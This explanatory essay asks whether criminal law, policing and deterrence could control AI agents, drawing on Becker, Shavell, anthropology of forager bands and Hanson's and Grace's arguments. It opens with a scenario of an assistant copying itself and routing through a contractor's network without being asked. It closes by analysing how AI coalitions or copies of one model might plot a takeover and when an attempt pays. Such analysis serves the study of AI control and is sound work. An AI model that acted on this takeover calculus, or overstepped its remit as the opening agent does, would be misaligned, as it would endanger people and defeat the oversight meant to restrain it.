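# Criminal law and policing as models for controlling AI

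## What the comparison claims and how punishment is meant to work

Under criminal law, a state forbids certain acts, such as theft and murder, and punishes the people who commit them. Police forces find those people and bring them to court. Both institutions have to work on people who have no particular wish to behave well, so some lawyers, economists and computer scientists have asked whether something similar could control artificial intelligence. Much AI safety research tries to give AI systems good aims so that they will not try to do harm. An approach modelled on criminal law is meant to work whatever aims the systems have, by penalising harm so that causing it works against those aims. It could serve as a fallback, or, for some writers, a replacement.

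The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an example set in 2030. An assistant on someone's phone offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the owner taps "yes". The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been running through a nearby defence contractor's network, which the owner never asked for. An AI is misaligned when its aims or conduct depart from what its makers or users intended. The term covers overzealous help like this as well as more sinister behaviour.

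### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from criminal law has five steps.

1. People want different things, and much of what they want is for themselves.
2. Many of them would therefore gain, at least now and then, by stealing from others or hurting them.
3. Norms and criminal law make theft and violence a bad bargain, so most people leave them alone most of the time.
4. Peace among people therefore does not depend on their sharing the same values.
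5. AI systems with values unlike human ones could live peacefully under law too.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims about humans, and step 4 is a conclusion about humans drawn from them. Anthropology, history and crime statistics are all relevant to these four steps. Step 5 is the inference to AI, which could fail even if the first four steps are true, because the facts that make punishment work on humans may not hold for machines.

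The argument about humans is old. Immanuel Kant wrote in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that even a race of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, as long as they had understanding. *Evil, yet righteous* (Bark, 2025) interprets legal coercion as central to that claim. The devils need understanding because a devil who cannot follow what the law threatens has no reason to obey it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, defend step 4 in *Societal and technological progress*. They argue that people who disagree deeply live together through conventions, norms and institutions, and have never needed to agree on what is good. Traffic law, for example, lets strangers with different destinations share a road. People may obey a rule because they accept the process behind it, because the state would force them to, because they profit from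 it, or because they are used to it. Leibo and colleagues want AI researchers to ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

However, Leibo and colleagues have in mind disagreements about religion, fairness and manners, and nearly everyone on both sides of these recoils from killing a neighbour. They themselves grant that pluralist societies often rely on widely held condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes. So step 4 looks right if it means that people need not share all their values, but much weaker if it means that they need not share any. An AI might lack the few values that nearly everyone shares. For such an AI, step 5 needs the stronger reading, in which law restrains behaviour without any help from conscience.

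*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a norm, the term used in step 3, as behaviour that a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages among strangers. One unwritten norm is how close to stand to someone in conversation. A law is a norm in the form of an explicit rule. The paper calls the approval or disapproval itself a "sanction", which would include a frown. Criminal law uses the word more narrowly, for a penalty, such as a parking fine, that others impose on an agent because it broke a rule. The narrower sense is the useful one here.

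Arbel and colleagues state step 5 outright. They argue that an AI will sometimes do harm if doing so promotes its goal, but that "competent agents will refrain" if the law imposes a sanction that, on balance, sets the goal back. Their argument assumes that the agent has goals and pursues them well, but it assumes nothing about consciousness. The economist Robin Hanson has made a version of the argument about robots.

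### Deterring, incapacitating, preventing

Deterrence is one way to stop harmful acts, and it works by making agents expect a sanction that outweighs the gain. For example, a driver sees an empty parking space reserved for someone else, thinks of the fine and drives on. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, points out that deterrence works only on a party who knows about the sanction and considers it, and only where the authorities can apply it.

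Incapacitation removes the offender's power to act. A court takes away a dangerous driver's licence, or an inspector closes a restaurant that serves spoiled food. Prison also incapacitates, and so would shutting down an AI. It works regardless of what the offender thinks of it. Shavell points out that if incapacitation were the only purpose of a sanction, the authorities would consider only how much harm the person is likely to do in future, and would have no reason in principle to wait for an offence. This fits poorly with ordinary ideas of justice. In practice, an offence is good evidence of danger, and requiring one also protects people from a state that might abuse the power.

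Prevention acts before an offence, making it impossible or harder to commit, whatever the agent wants. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses the example of a reservoir. The authorities could post guards and punish polluters, but a fence may be cheaper, and it also keeps out people who would not have been caught. In other cases, punishment is cheaper. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent much bad driving but would be far too expensive, so states let people drive and punish those who do it badly.

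Most crimes require both a harmful act and a guilty mind, or mens rea, which means intention, knowledge or recklessness. Someone who takes another traveller's suitcase, believing it to be their own, is not a thief, and a hunter who shoots another hunter he had no reason to notice has committed no crime. Shavell defines intending a result as desiring it and acting in a way that one believes will make it more likely. It is far from obvious that any of the agents in the story of the slow internet connection desired or believed anything in a sense that a court would accept. This matters a lot for whether a court could convict them, but it may not matter much for deterrence, since a threat can work on anything that adjusts its conduct to avoid penalties.

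### Becker's model

The Chicago economist Gary Becker published the standard account of deterrence in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint), he assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Utility measures how much the person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The model is tempting to apply to AI partly because it has no special theory of the criminal mind that a machine would have to fit.

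Call the offender's income from the offence Y, the chance of punishment p and the sanction f. Becker writes the expected utility of offending as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U turns income into utility. In the simplest case utility is just money, and the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. Writing g for the gain, and supposing that the agent would otherwise have earned nothing, the rule is:

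offend if g > p × f.

If an offence brings a gain of 1,000 and carries a sanction of 4,000, a 20% chance of punishment makes the expected sanction 800. The offence is then worth 200 on average, so a self-interested agent commits it. At a 30% chance, the expected sanction is 1,200, the offence loses 200 on average, and the agent is deterred. The break-even chance is 25%. The agent acts on the chance it perceives, which may be far from the true one. Shavell notes that authorities rarely publish these probabilities and that people handle small probabilities badly.

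The rule depends on both the certainty of punishment (p) and its severity (f). For an agent that cares only about averages, the two are interchangeable, and doubling either one in the example raises the expected cost from 800 to 1,600. But an agent that dislikes risk responds more to severity, and one that enjoys risk responds more to certainty. Judges have long said that certainty deters better, and Becker concludes from this that offenders on the whole like risk. Shavell's explanation is that very large sanctions may be ineffective because people cannot pay them. Nobody knows what attitude to risk an AI agent would have.

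Because police are expensive and heavier fines cost little to impose, the model tends to favor rare but severe punishment. A fine of 1,000 with a 10% chance and a fine of 10,000 with a 1% chance both have an expected cost of 100, but the second needs far less policing. However, the larger fine only works on someone who has 10,000. Shavell gives the example of a person with $5,000 who stands to gain $100 from an offense and has a 1% chance of being caught. Even a fine that takes everything has an expected cost of $50, which is less than the gain, so it doesn't deter them.

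In that case better policing would help, because any chance of punishment above 2% would deter the agent. But if the gain is 1,000 and the most that anyone can take from the agent is 900, the agent comes out 100 ahead even when punishment is certain. When the gain exceeds the largest loss that others can impose, no chance of capture is high enough, because p cannot exceed 1. That loss includes any loot the authorities recover, so the problem is worst for gains that nobody can take back, such as a rival's death or a secret that is already out. Lawyers call a wrongdoer with too little to lose judgment-proof.

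Shavell thinks this is a large part of why criminal law exists. He supposes that the murder rate would "mushroom" if the only penalty were a fine. In the American figures he uses, from around 2000, households headed by someone under 35 had a median wealth of less than $9,000, and about 42% of murders led to imprisonment, so the expected fine for a typical young killer would be at most $3,780. Prison makes a larger penalty possible, because a person with no money can still lose years of freedom. It depends on people having bodies that a state can lock up and limited lives, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a program that can be copied.

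Even where punishment works, it leaves some crime. Becker looks for the policy with the lowest total cost, counting both the harm from offences and the cost of police, courts and prisons, and that policy generally allows some crime. Shavell reaches the same result, because past some point another detective costs more than the offences he would deter. This approach is sensible for a city that can absorb some burglaries, but much less reassuring if a single offence could do irreparable damage.

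### Four conditions for deterrence

Becker writes the chance of punishment as one number, but it depends on three things. Somebody has to notice the offence and trace it to the agent that committed it, and the enforcers have to be both able and willing to punish that agent. If they trace 80% of offences, are able to punish the culprit in 90% of those cases, and do so in 40% of the cases that remain, the chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 29%. A sanction of 4,000 then amounts to an expected penalty of 1,152, which is enough to deter a gain of 1,000. If willingness falls from 40% to 30%, the expected penalty drops to 864 and no longer deters the offence, even though detection is as good as before.

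So deterrence works only if the agent has something to lose, others detect its offences and trace them to it, the enforcers together are stronger than the agent, and the enforcers stay willing to enforce.

A sanction must take away something the agent itself values. Taking money from an agent that has no use for it is not a meaningful sanction. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a legal paper, casts doubt on whether threats will deter AI agents at all, because their motives may differ markedly from those of people and companies. An agent may also fully understand a sanction and carry on regardless, as one did in the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

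Even human offenders are not traced reliably. Shavell estimates that only about 8% of reported thefts in the United States ended with someone incarcerated. But a human thief has one body and stays the same person from the theft to the trial. In the story of the slow internet connection, some of the agents no longer exist by the time the FBI calls, and nobody will admit responsibility for the one that approved the routing. Arbel and colleagues stress that punishing the wrong AI does not deter the one that committed the offense.

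Becker includes the cost of police and courts in his model but assumes that they can overpower anyone they convict. This is a fair assumption for humans, since a police force can overpower any single burglar. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the possibility that AI agents more capable than humans could become impossible to disable or destroy, and the size of the sanction set by law would then be irrelevant.

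Willingness to report and punish wrongdoing is easy to overlook because most people have a fair amount of it. Reporting a crime takes effort and may invite revenge, and Shavell observes that pure self-interest would often lead people to keep quiet. He attributes much of the reporting that does happen to a desire for retribution. But according to *Superintelligence and Law*, those who design AI agents may be reluctant to build in sanctions that would cost them business.

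When one of the conditions fails, the other methods may still work. An agent with nothing to lose can ignore a fine, but its owners can still shut it down. If nobody can tell which agent did the harm, nobody can shut it down either, and only the fence around the reservoir is left. Shavell recommends prevention when offenders are hard to identify or have little to lose. But someone has to be willing to pay for a fence before anything has gone wrong, and the fence has to be strong enough to stop whoever wants to get in.

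## How forager bands and modern police restrain dangerous people

Nomadic hunter-gatherers, or foragers, live in bands of a few dozen people without police, courts or prisons. They have violent and domineering members too, so their record is some evidence of how far people can keep the peace without a state. For *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm searched perhaps half of the accounts of such groups available in English or French for reports of what bands do to a man who tries to dominate the others. He found a few dozen usable ones.

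### How a band deals with a bully

Forager bands usually start with talk when they restrain someone. People gossip about one another constantly, and most of them behave better because they know it. They criticize and then mock anyone who boasts or gives orders. The !Kung of the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa, also called the Ju/'hoansi, belittle a successful hunter even if he hasn't boasted. When he kills a large animal, the others grumble about having to carry home a pile of bones. One of their healers explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, and "someday his pride will make him kill somebody".

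If mockery fails, the band may ignore the man's orders, stop speaking to him, drive him out or move away without him. Exile is a severe penalty where people depend on shared food, and in the Arctic, living alone meant almost certain death. The last resort is to kill him, and Boehm found reports of these executions on three continents. Often the whole band agrees to the killing and leaves it to one of the man's relatives, which removes the risk that his family will take revenge.

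Forager bands can restrain dangerous people because anyone with a hunting weapon can kill anyone else. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a man can kill someone he fears, at little risk to himself, by ambushing them or attacking while they sleep. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. Boehm calls the resulting social order a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which the many jointly dominate anyone who would otherwise dominate them.

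The weak point of forager bands is that people may be unwilling to act, since whoever speaks up first against a killer may be his next victim. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman who killed repeatedly while the rest of his group treated him with great "respect". Boehm guesses that somebody dealt with him eventually, but the explorers' reports end too soon to confirm it.

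*The Dobe Ju/'hoansi* (Lee, 2016) has the best count of killings in a single forager society. Richard Lee went to the Kalahari in the 1960s, a few years after a popular book had described the !Kung as "the harmless people". He was inclined to believe this until he heard people repeatedly date events by who had killed whom that year. Through persistent questioning, he recorded 22 killings and 15 non-fatal woundings from 1920 to 1955. All 25 killers were men, as were 19 of the 22 victims. Fifteen of the killings were part of feuds, in which one killing led to another.

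Four men died in what Lee calls executions. The most dramatic case was that of /Twi, who had already killed two people when the community ambushed him in daylight. He killed a third man and wounded a woman while defending himself. As he lay dying, all the men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after his death the women joined the men in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility. Lee thought this society without rulers had briefly turned itself into a state.

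These executions were rare, and /Twi was executed only after he had killed twice. Another man, Gau, killed three people in a feud and survived two attempts to stop him. Two members of his group died in the second attempt, one of them a woman bystander. Gau died only years later, when a young man from outside the feud caught him by surprise. Without a court, it is hard to tell a punishment from a new offence, and the dead man's relatives may well see his killing as an offence.

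Our World in Data puts the !Kung rate of violent death at 42 per 100,000 people a year before any state had authority over them and 29 afterwards. The murder rate in the United States has recently been between about 5 and 7. The !Kung figures cover so few people that one feud can change them considerably, and specialists still disagree about how violent the !Kung were, as the website Peaceful Societies points out. But the !Kung themselves seem to have thought they needed a court. In 1948 the Tswana, a neighbouring people, appointed a headman who heard disputes, and the !Kung began bringing him their serious conflicts. Lee's explanation is that the court spared them from settling these conflicts themselves under threat of retaliation. There were two more killings in the Dobe area, and the killers were jailed. After that there were none for about twenty years.

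That is fairly good evidence that law adds some restraint, because the people and their upbringing were much the same before and after. It isn't conclusive, because killings rose again in the late 1970s at a settlement run by the South African authorities, which had more government than before but also crowding and heavy drinking.

Most punishment among the !Kung is verbal. For *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), Wiessner analysed 308 conversations she had recorded in the 1970s and 1990s. In 171 of them, someone criticised a person for breaking a norm. Of these, 22% involved mocking or joking, 41% plain criticism, 35% harsh criticism and 2% violence. One respected man who owned cattle sat silently while others complained that he was acting like a big shot and not sharing his meat. Afterwards he remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and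 shared the meat widely.

Talk like this works because the target depends on the people talking. In Wiessner's account, people who complain harshly are unlikely to share food with the target until their anger has passed. Punishers also take risks, since they may lose a hunter whose meat they eat, or start a fight. Men left the open complaints about meat to women, which lowered the risk of violence between men. When groups punished someone, everyone present joined in only about a third of the time, and some people held back so that the offender would still have friends in the camp.

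### Did executions make humans tamer?

The executions Boehm describes may have not only kept order in particular bands but also changed human nature, because if groups killed their most aggressive men for long enough, those men would have left fewer children. Richard Wrangham, a Harvard biologist, develops this idea in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021). He distinguishes reactive aggression, which is hot-tempered and impulsive, from proactive aggression, which is planned. He thinks humans have become much less prone to reactive aggression over the past 300,000 years, or at least 12,000 generations, but have kept proactive aggression.

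Wrangham's evidence is partly anatomical. Domesticated animals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild relatives. In a Russian experiment, researchers bred foxes only for tameness, and the foxes also developed shorter jaws and floppy ears. Fossils of *Homo sapiens* show some of the same changes from about 300,000 years ago, which is why Wrangham describes humans as self-domesticated.

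Killing within the group could not have done this alone, because chimpanzees do it too. Boehm had collected reports of 13 severe gang attacks on male chimpanzees by members of their own group, and took them as a sign that chimpanzees also eliminate bullies. Wrangham reviewed the cases and found that the alpha male, the chief bully, was an attacker in six and a victim in only three. The attacks looked like unplanned fights over rank in which the gang's leader ended up dominant.

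Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, argues that humans can kill the strongest man in their group mainly because language lets weaker people conspire against him. A chimpanzee that resents the alpha cannot find out whether others feel the same, or arrange to meet them tomorrow at a certain place. Humans can do both, so they can choose a moment when the victim is unable to fight back. Wrangham rejects weapons as the explanation because people were making good throwing spears at least 400,000 years ago, and other human species that show no signs of domestication had weapons too.

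The hypothesis is hard to test. Wrangham concedes that nobody knows how often people executed one another in the distant past, and that nobody has formally modelled when subordinates benefit from killing an alpha. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, reject the comparison with domestic animals. They argue that humans, like other highly social mammals, evolved better control over their emotions and can hold back aggression or call it up as the situation and its norms require. Biologists also disagree about how domestication changes animals. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, accept that domesticated species share certain traits but attribute them mainly to changes in how captive animals mate and breed. Other biologists doubt that the shared set of traits exists.

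If Wrangham is even partly right, modern criminal law governs a species that earlier punishment had already made easier to govern. An AI agent has no such ancestry. Its developers might get a similar result by training it to be docile, but that would mean shaping its aims, which the argument from criminal law was supposed to make unnecessary.

### People who pay to punish

In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) tested whether people would pay to punish others when they gained nothing by it. Students played in groups of four. Each received 20 units of money per round and could keep them or put some into a common pot, and every unit in the pot paid 0.4 units to each player. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 units, but a player who kept his 20 while the other three gave everything ended with 44. Keeping all 20 units earned a player 12 more than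 giving them all, whatever the others did.

The students played six rounds like this and six in which they could pay to punish the others after seeing what each had given. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target, so the rest of the group had to spend four units in total to cancel the gain from giving nothing. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that no one met the same player twice. A punisher could therefore never benefit if the target behaved better later. A purely selfish player would never punish, and a selfish player who expected the others not to punish would give nothing.

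Even so, more than four in five of the students punished at least once. Contributions shrank in the rounds without punishment. According to Sigmund's (2007) review of this research, contributions quickly rose to almost 100% with punishment, even in groups that were new each round.

This result weakens the claim that peace does not depend on people's values. Becker's model shows how to deter a selfish offender, but it assumes that someone will enforce the law. In the experiment, the threat of punishment was credible only because many players were angry enough at free-riders to pay to punish them. If every player had been selfish and calculating, no one would have enforced the same rules.

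People also sometimes punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In places such as Boston and Copenhagen, people mostly punished those who gave less than they did. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also spent a lot on punishing those who gave more, possibly as revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Punishing more generous players was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where surveys found weak norms of civic cooperation. Giving agents the power to punish therefore doesn't guarantee order, because a lot depends on whom they punish.

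### What police add

A police force turns punishment into a paid job. An officer does not need to be angry with a burglar or related to the victim to arrest the burglar, and the burglar's brothers have less reason to start a feud with someone who is only doing his job for the state.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on deterrence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the certainty of punishment matters much more than its severity, and that the part of certainty that matters is the chance of getting caught. There is little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters many people. In Florida, for example, the expected punishment jumps when an offender turns 18 and moves from the juvenile courts to the adult ones, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending hardly fell at that age. Nagin also stresses that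 police deter a lot of crime just by being visible. An officer standing outside a shop makes it harder to rob, in addition to posing a threat of arrest.

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because cities send more police to places with more crime. In July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people, and the government responded by posting police guards around the clock at Jewish and Muslim institutions. The location of these buildings had nothing to do with car theft, so Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky could estimate the guards' effect on it. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), they compared car thefts on 876 city blocks before and after the guards arrived. Car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about 75% relative to the others, but there was no clear effect one or two blocks away.

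Where no guard is present, offenders usually avoid being charged. In 2022, according to the FBI, American police cleared 52% of murders, 37% of violent crimes overall and 12% of property crimes. Clearing a crime usually means arresting and charging someone, so fewer cases than this end in a conviction. These percentages also cover only crimes known to police. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' survey for the same year, victims said they had reported only about 32% of property crimes. Multiplying 12% by 32% suggests that about 4% of property crimes led to a charge, although the two figures cover slightly different offences.

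At those odds, stealing a $1,000 bicycle is a bad bet only if the thief expects a penalty worth more than $25,000. Courts rarely punish a first offender that heavily. Someone who steals for a living runs a greater risk, because a 4% chance of a charge per theft becomes about one in three over ten thefts. But most people who pass an unlocked bicycle leave it alone without working out the odds.

### Where enforcement fails

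Some crimes go unnoticed. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, murdered about 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, mostly with injections of opiates. Many of the victims were elderly, and he certified the causes of death himself. When another local doctor reported in 1998 that Shipman's patients were dying too often, the police investigated and found nothing, and he killed three more people before his arrest. Shipman had a career, a family and his freedom to lose, and the police could have overpowered him at any time, but neither fact restrained him while his murders looked like natural deaths. The same could happen wherever people rely on a human or AI expert whose work they cannot check.

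Offenders can also move. In 2016 Bogotá doubled police patrols on some of its worst streets, and Christopher Blattman and colleagues, in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), studied the results in a randomised experiment on 1,919 streets. Much of the property crime seemed to shift to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3%. There were signs that murders and rapes fell across the city, which makes sense if these crimes depend more on a particular quarrel or victim and are harder to move to another street.

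Punishment cannot deter someone who has decided to die. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing himself and 149 others. Prevention failed too, because airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the reinforced door stopped the captain from getting back in. Punishment may still deter psychopaths, since a person without remorse may care a great deal about his own future.

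Organised criminals can weaken both enforcers' power and their willingness to use it. The *Global study on homicide 2011* (2011) names organised crime, drug trafficking and youth gangs as the main reasons for high murder rates in some regions, while killings by partners and relatives account for a larger share in others. In October 2019 Mexican soldiers seized Ovidio Guzmán, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, in Culiacán. Gunmen blocked the roads and attacked the soldiers, and the government had him released the same day. Mexico as a whole was far stronger than the cartel, but its government was not willing to accept the losses needed to win that day. It took more than three years to capture him again. The cartel also bribed Genaro García Luna, Mexico's former security minister, whom a New York jury convicted in 2023 of taking its money.

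The worst offenders have been governments. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's political police shot about 680,000 people, according to their own records, partly to fill quotas the leadership had set for each region. The police were efficient and the punishments severe, but nobody could arrest Stalin. In a forager band, the people who might need to stop a killer have their own weapons. A state ends feuds by giving a few people control of most of the force, which makes citizens safer from each other but more exposed to whoever controls the police. An AI system strong enough to police other AI systems would raise the same problem.

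### How much of the peace comes from law

The nearest thing to an experiment on removing the police took place in wartime Denmark. In September 1944 the German occupiers arrested much of the Danish police force, and for the rest of the war only an improvised guard corps patrolled the streets. According to Johannes Andenæs's *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (1966), robberies in Copenhagen soon rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred, even though courts increased the penalties for those who were caught. Fraud and embezzlement did not rise much. Andenæs's explanation is that a victim of fraud usually knows who did it, so losing the police lowered the odds of capture much less than it did for robbery.

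A tenfold rise in robbery shows that fear of arrest had been holding some people back. It also suggests that they were a small minority, because Copenhagen could have had far more than a hundred robberies a month if everyone who might profit had tried it. It is hard to conclude more, since goods were scarce during the war and people may have felt differently about the law under an occupying power.

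Surveys also suggest that people obey the law only partly out of fear. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), asking about offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. Their views on whether an act was wrong and whether the authorities were legitimate predicted their behaviour better than their estimates of the risk of being caught. People do not always know or admit why they behave well, and the offences were minor, so the survey cannot show what stops would-be murderers.

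Fehr and Gächter's game separates the effects of goodwill and fear more clearly. In the first round without punishment, players had nothing to fear but still gave roughly half of their money. They gave less and less over the next rounds, largely because the initially generous players did not want to be taken advantage of. Habit, empathy and upbringing seem to produce much of the initial cooperation, and punishment protects it from people who would exploit it.

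A police force can also stay small because a large share of people would not rob anyone even during a police strike. Suppose the police can solve 80 cases a month. If there are 100 offences, an offender has an 80% chance of getting caught, but if there are 1,000, the chance falls to 8%. If everyone offended whenever they stood to gain, one wave of crime would lower the risk for the next person and so invite more. People's reluctance to offend mostly protects human societies from this. AI agents without such reluctance would have to be deterred nearly all the time, and if they were copies of one model, they might well notice at the same moment that the police were busy.

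## Hanson's case that robots need law more than shared values

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*, that people should worry less about what future robots want and more about whether they obey the law. He thought his students and a group of experts had both missed this main point. When he asked his students what kind of robots they would like to live with, most wanted weak ones that died young, were easy to kill and had no values of their own. The experts, about two dozen people at a workshop he attended, mostly agreed that it was very important to give robots the right values.

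Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to leave home and choose another country. Most emigrants want a place that pays for their skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps robbers and killers under control. Hardly anyone would look for a nation of short, sickly and stupid people, or pick one by how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks a country should choose its immigrants the same way and welcome capable people who keep the law. Their values matter a little. A hiker may prefer neighbours who stay off the trails, and someone who loves an unusual cuisine gains from neighbours who love it too, because more shops will stock it. But Hanson expects these effects to be small compared with the benefits of peace and productive work, unless the newcomers are numerous enough to repeal the law by vote or unhappy enough to revolt.

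Hanson applies this to robots in two stages. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, they resemble immigrants, and people should want them to be as capable as possible so that both sides gain from working together. Once robots far surpass people, humans become more like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have no skills to sell and live on savings, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. He expects the robot economy to be so rich that human savings would buy a comfortable life.

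Hanson thinks these savings would be safe if robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. Shared law already protects a British pensioner in Spain in a similar way. He may be too frail to fight off a burglar, but the courts and banks that protect his money also protect Spaniards' money, so Spaniards have their own reasons to keep those institutions working.

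Humans would first need to have savings. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a world where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly. Wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a human needs to live on, while people who own capital become very wealthy. Anyone without capital would be like a retiree without a pension. The forecast also assumes strong protection of property rights, but Hanson has to explain why those rights would be protected.

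Katja Grace, a researcher who later co-founded AI Impacts, added that obedience to rules is easier to check than values. She grants that an AI that truly wanted what humans want would be better than one that merely traded with them. But outsiders can rarely tell whether an agent cleverer than they are has the values it is supposed to have. The same is true of companies. With some effort, an inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but nobody can work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by the values that most people share. Critics reply that makers who can build in obedience could build in good values too. Even if they can, everyone else has to trust that they have done so. Grace makes an exception for the case where the first powerful AI is so strong that only its programmer gets a say in what happens, because then the AI's values matter most.

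### Why the strong might protect the weak

Grace at first doubted that law could protect humans from far more powerful AI systems. It seemed that a calculating AI would rob or kill a human as soon as it would gain more from the human's property than it would lose by taking it, including anything the human might still produce. She partly changed her mind when she noticed that this reasoning considers only one AI and one human, while in a world of many agents, others may react to the robbery or killing.

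Suppose no agent in a group is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. In Grace's account, law can prevent this because a very large group commits in advance to siding with whoever is attacked in any smaller conflict. An agent that attacks a weaker one then faces a much stronger group.

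The victim needs hardly any power of its own. If 100 AIs have one unit of power each and humanity has one unit in total, an AI that robs humans faces 99 other AIs, and a gang of ten faces 90. This works as long as there is an enforcing majority, meaning agents who together hold most of the power and are committed to acting against whoever breaks the law. The forager bands that Boehm studied enforced their rules in the same way, using spears and poisoned arrows.

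Grace uses "law" to mean only rules that stop agents from dominating one another. If a parliament made it legal to rob one ethnic group, she would count that as an attack on the law by a new coalition.

She gives two reasons why an enforcing majority might hold together whatever its members are like. One is that defection is hard to organise, because a plotter has to win over agents with most of the power before anyone loyal hears of the plan. Everyone he approaches risks punishment just for keeping quiet about it, so has good reason to report him. A bigger conspiracy is also easier to notice, and the majority will take it more seriously.

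The other reason is that a successful raid makes the next one more likely. Say that 60 of the 100 AIs combine to rob the other 40. The 60 are now richer, but they have also shown that robbery works, and 31 of them could rob the other 29. An AI that can't predict which side it will be on has about an even chance of becoming a victim. Some AIs may be confident of staying on the winning side, but the rest have reason to stay out of the first raid, which makes it harder to find 60 volunteers.

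Grace also describes two sources of stability that may be unique to humans. The first is empathy. Most people would probably refuse to rob a powerless minority even if it were safe and life went back to normal afterwards, so the fact that nobody conspires against the left-handed is poor evidence for the power of law. Sociopaths are not a good test either, because they live among people who have empathy. Grace suggests looking at groups most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She suspects that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she has not looked into this extensively.

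The second is conformity, which probably helps keep any existing order in place. But once enough people change sides, conformists follow quickly, so a society of conformists may last longer and then collapse faster. Grace sees no clear reason to expect robots to be less conformist than people. Copying other agents makes more sense the better their judgement is.

### How many plotters a takeover needs

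A defection becomes much harder to organise as the number of agents who must join grows. Suppose a plotter must recruit 50 others, each with a 5% chance of informing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With only two recruits, the chance is about 90%.

So a world in which three AIs together have as much power as everyone else is much more dangerous than one in which power is spread among thousands. But Grace thinks very powerful AIs don't always make law less stable. If there are enough of them, a plotter among them has as much trouble finding a majority as a human plotter does today, and the weakness of humans makes little difference.

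The calculation changes if the recruits are copies of one model. Fifty copies that receive the same request in the same circumstances may well all give the same answer. In that case the 5% is the chance that any of them informs, and the plot stays secret 95% of the time however many copies join. If the recruits are ten copies each of five different models, and each model makes one decision for all its copies, the plot stays secret about 77% of the time. The law's protection depends on the number of separate decisions, so a count of agents can be very misleading.

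Copies could also make plotting harder. If a model almost always reports requests to join a plot, a plotter cannot safely approach any of its copies, even if there are a million of them. But this reliability would probably come from training, so it would still depend on the model's values.

Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of AI, gave a reason to expect copies to stick together. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he considers emulations, software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do their work and that people could copy cheaply. He argues that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such members are hard to frighten into informing, since they care more about the group than about their own survival. Shulman adds that copies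 diverge after copying, which would restore some independence, and that superorganisms might help solve global coordination problems. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes the paper as extra support for the view that one powerful mind will soon rule the world, a view he had debated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Why a takeover differs from a theft

The police may still catch a thief who escapes them today. But they can't punish an AI that takes control of them or becomes stronger than all of them together, so an AI risks punishment only if its takeover fails.

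Call the chance of success s, the prize W and the loss on failure L. An agent that cares only about averages makes the attempt if

s × W > (1 − s) × L.

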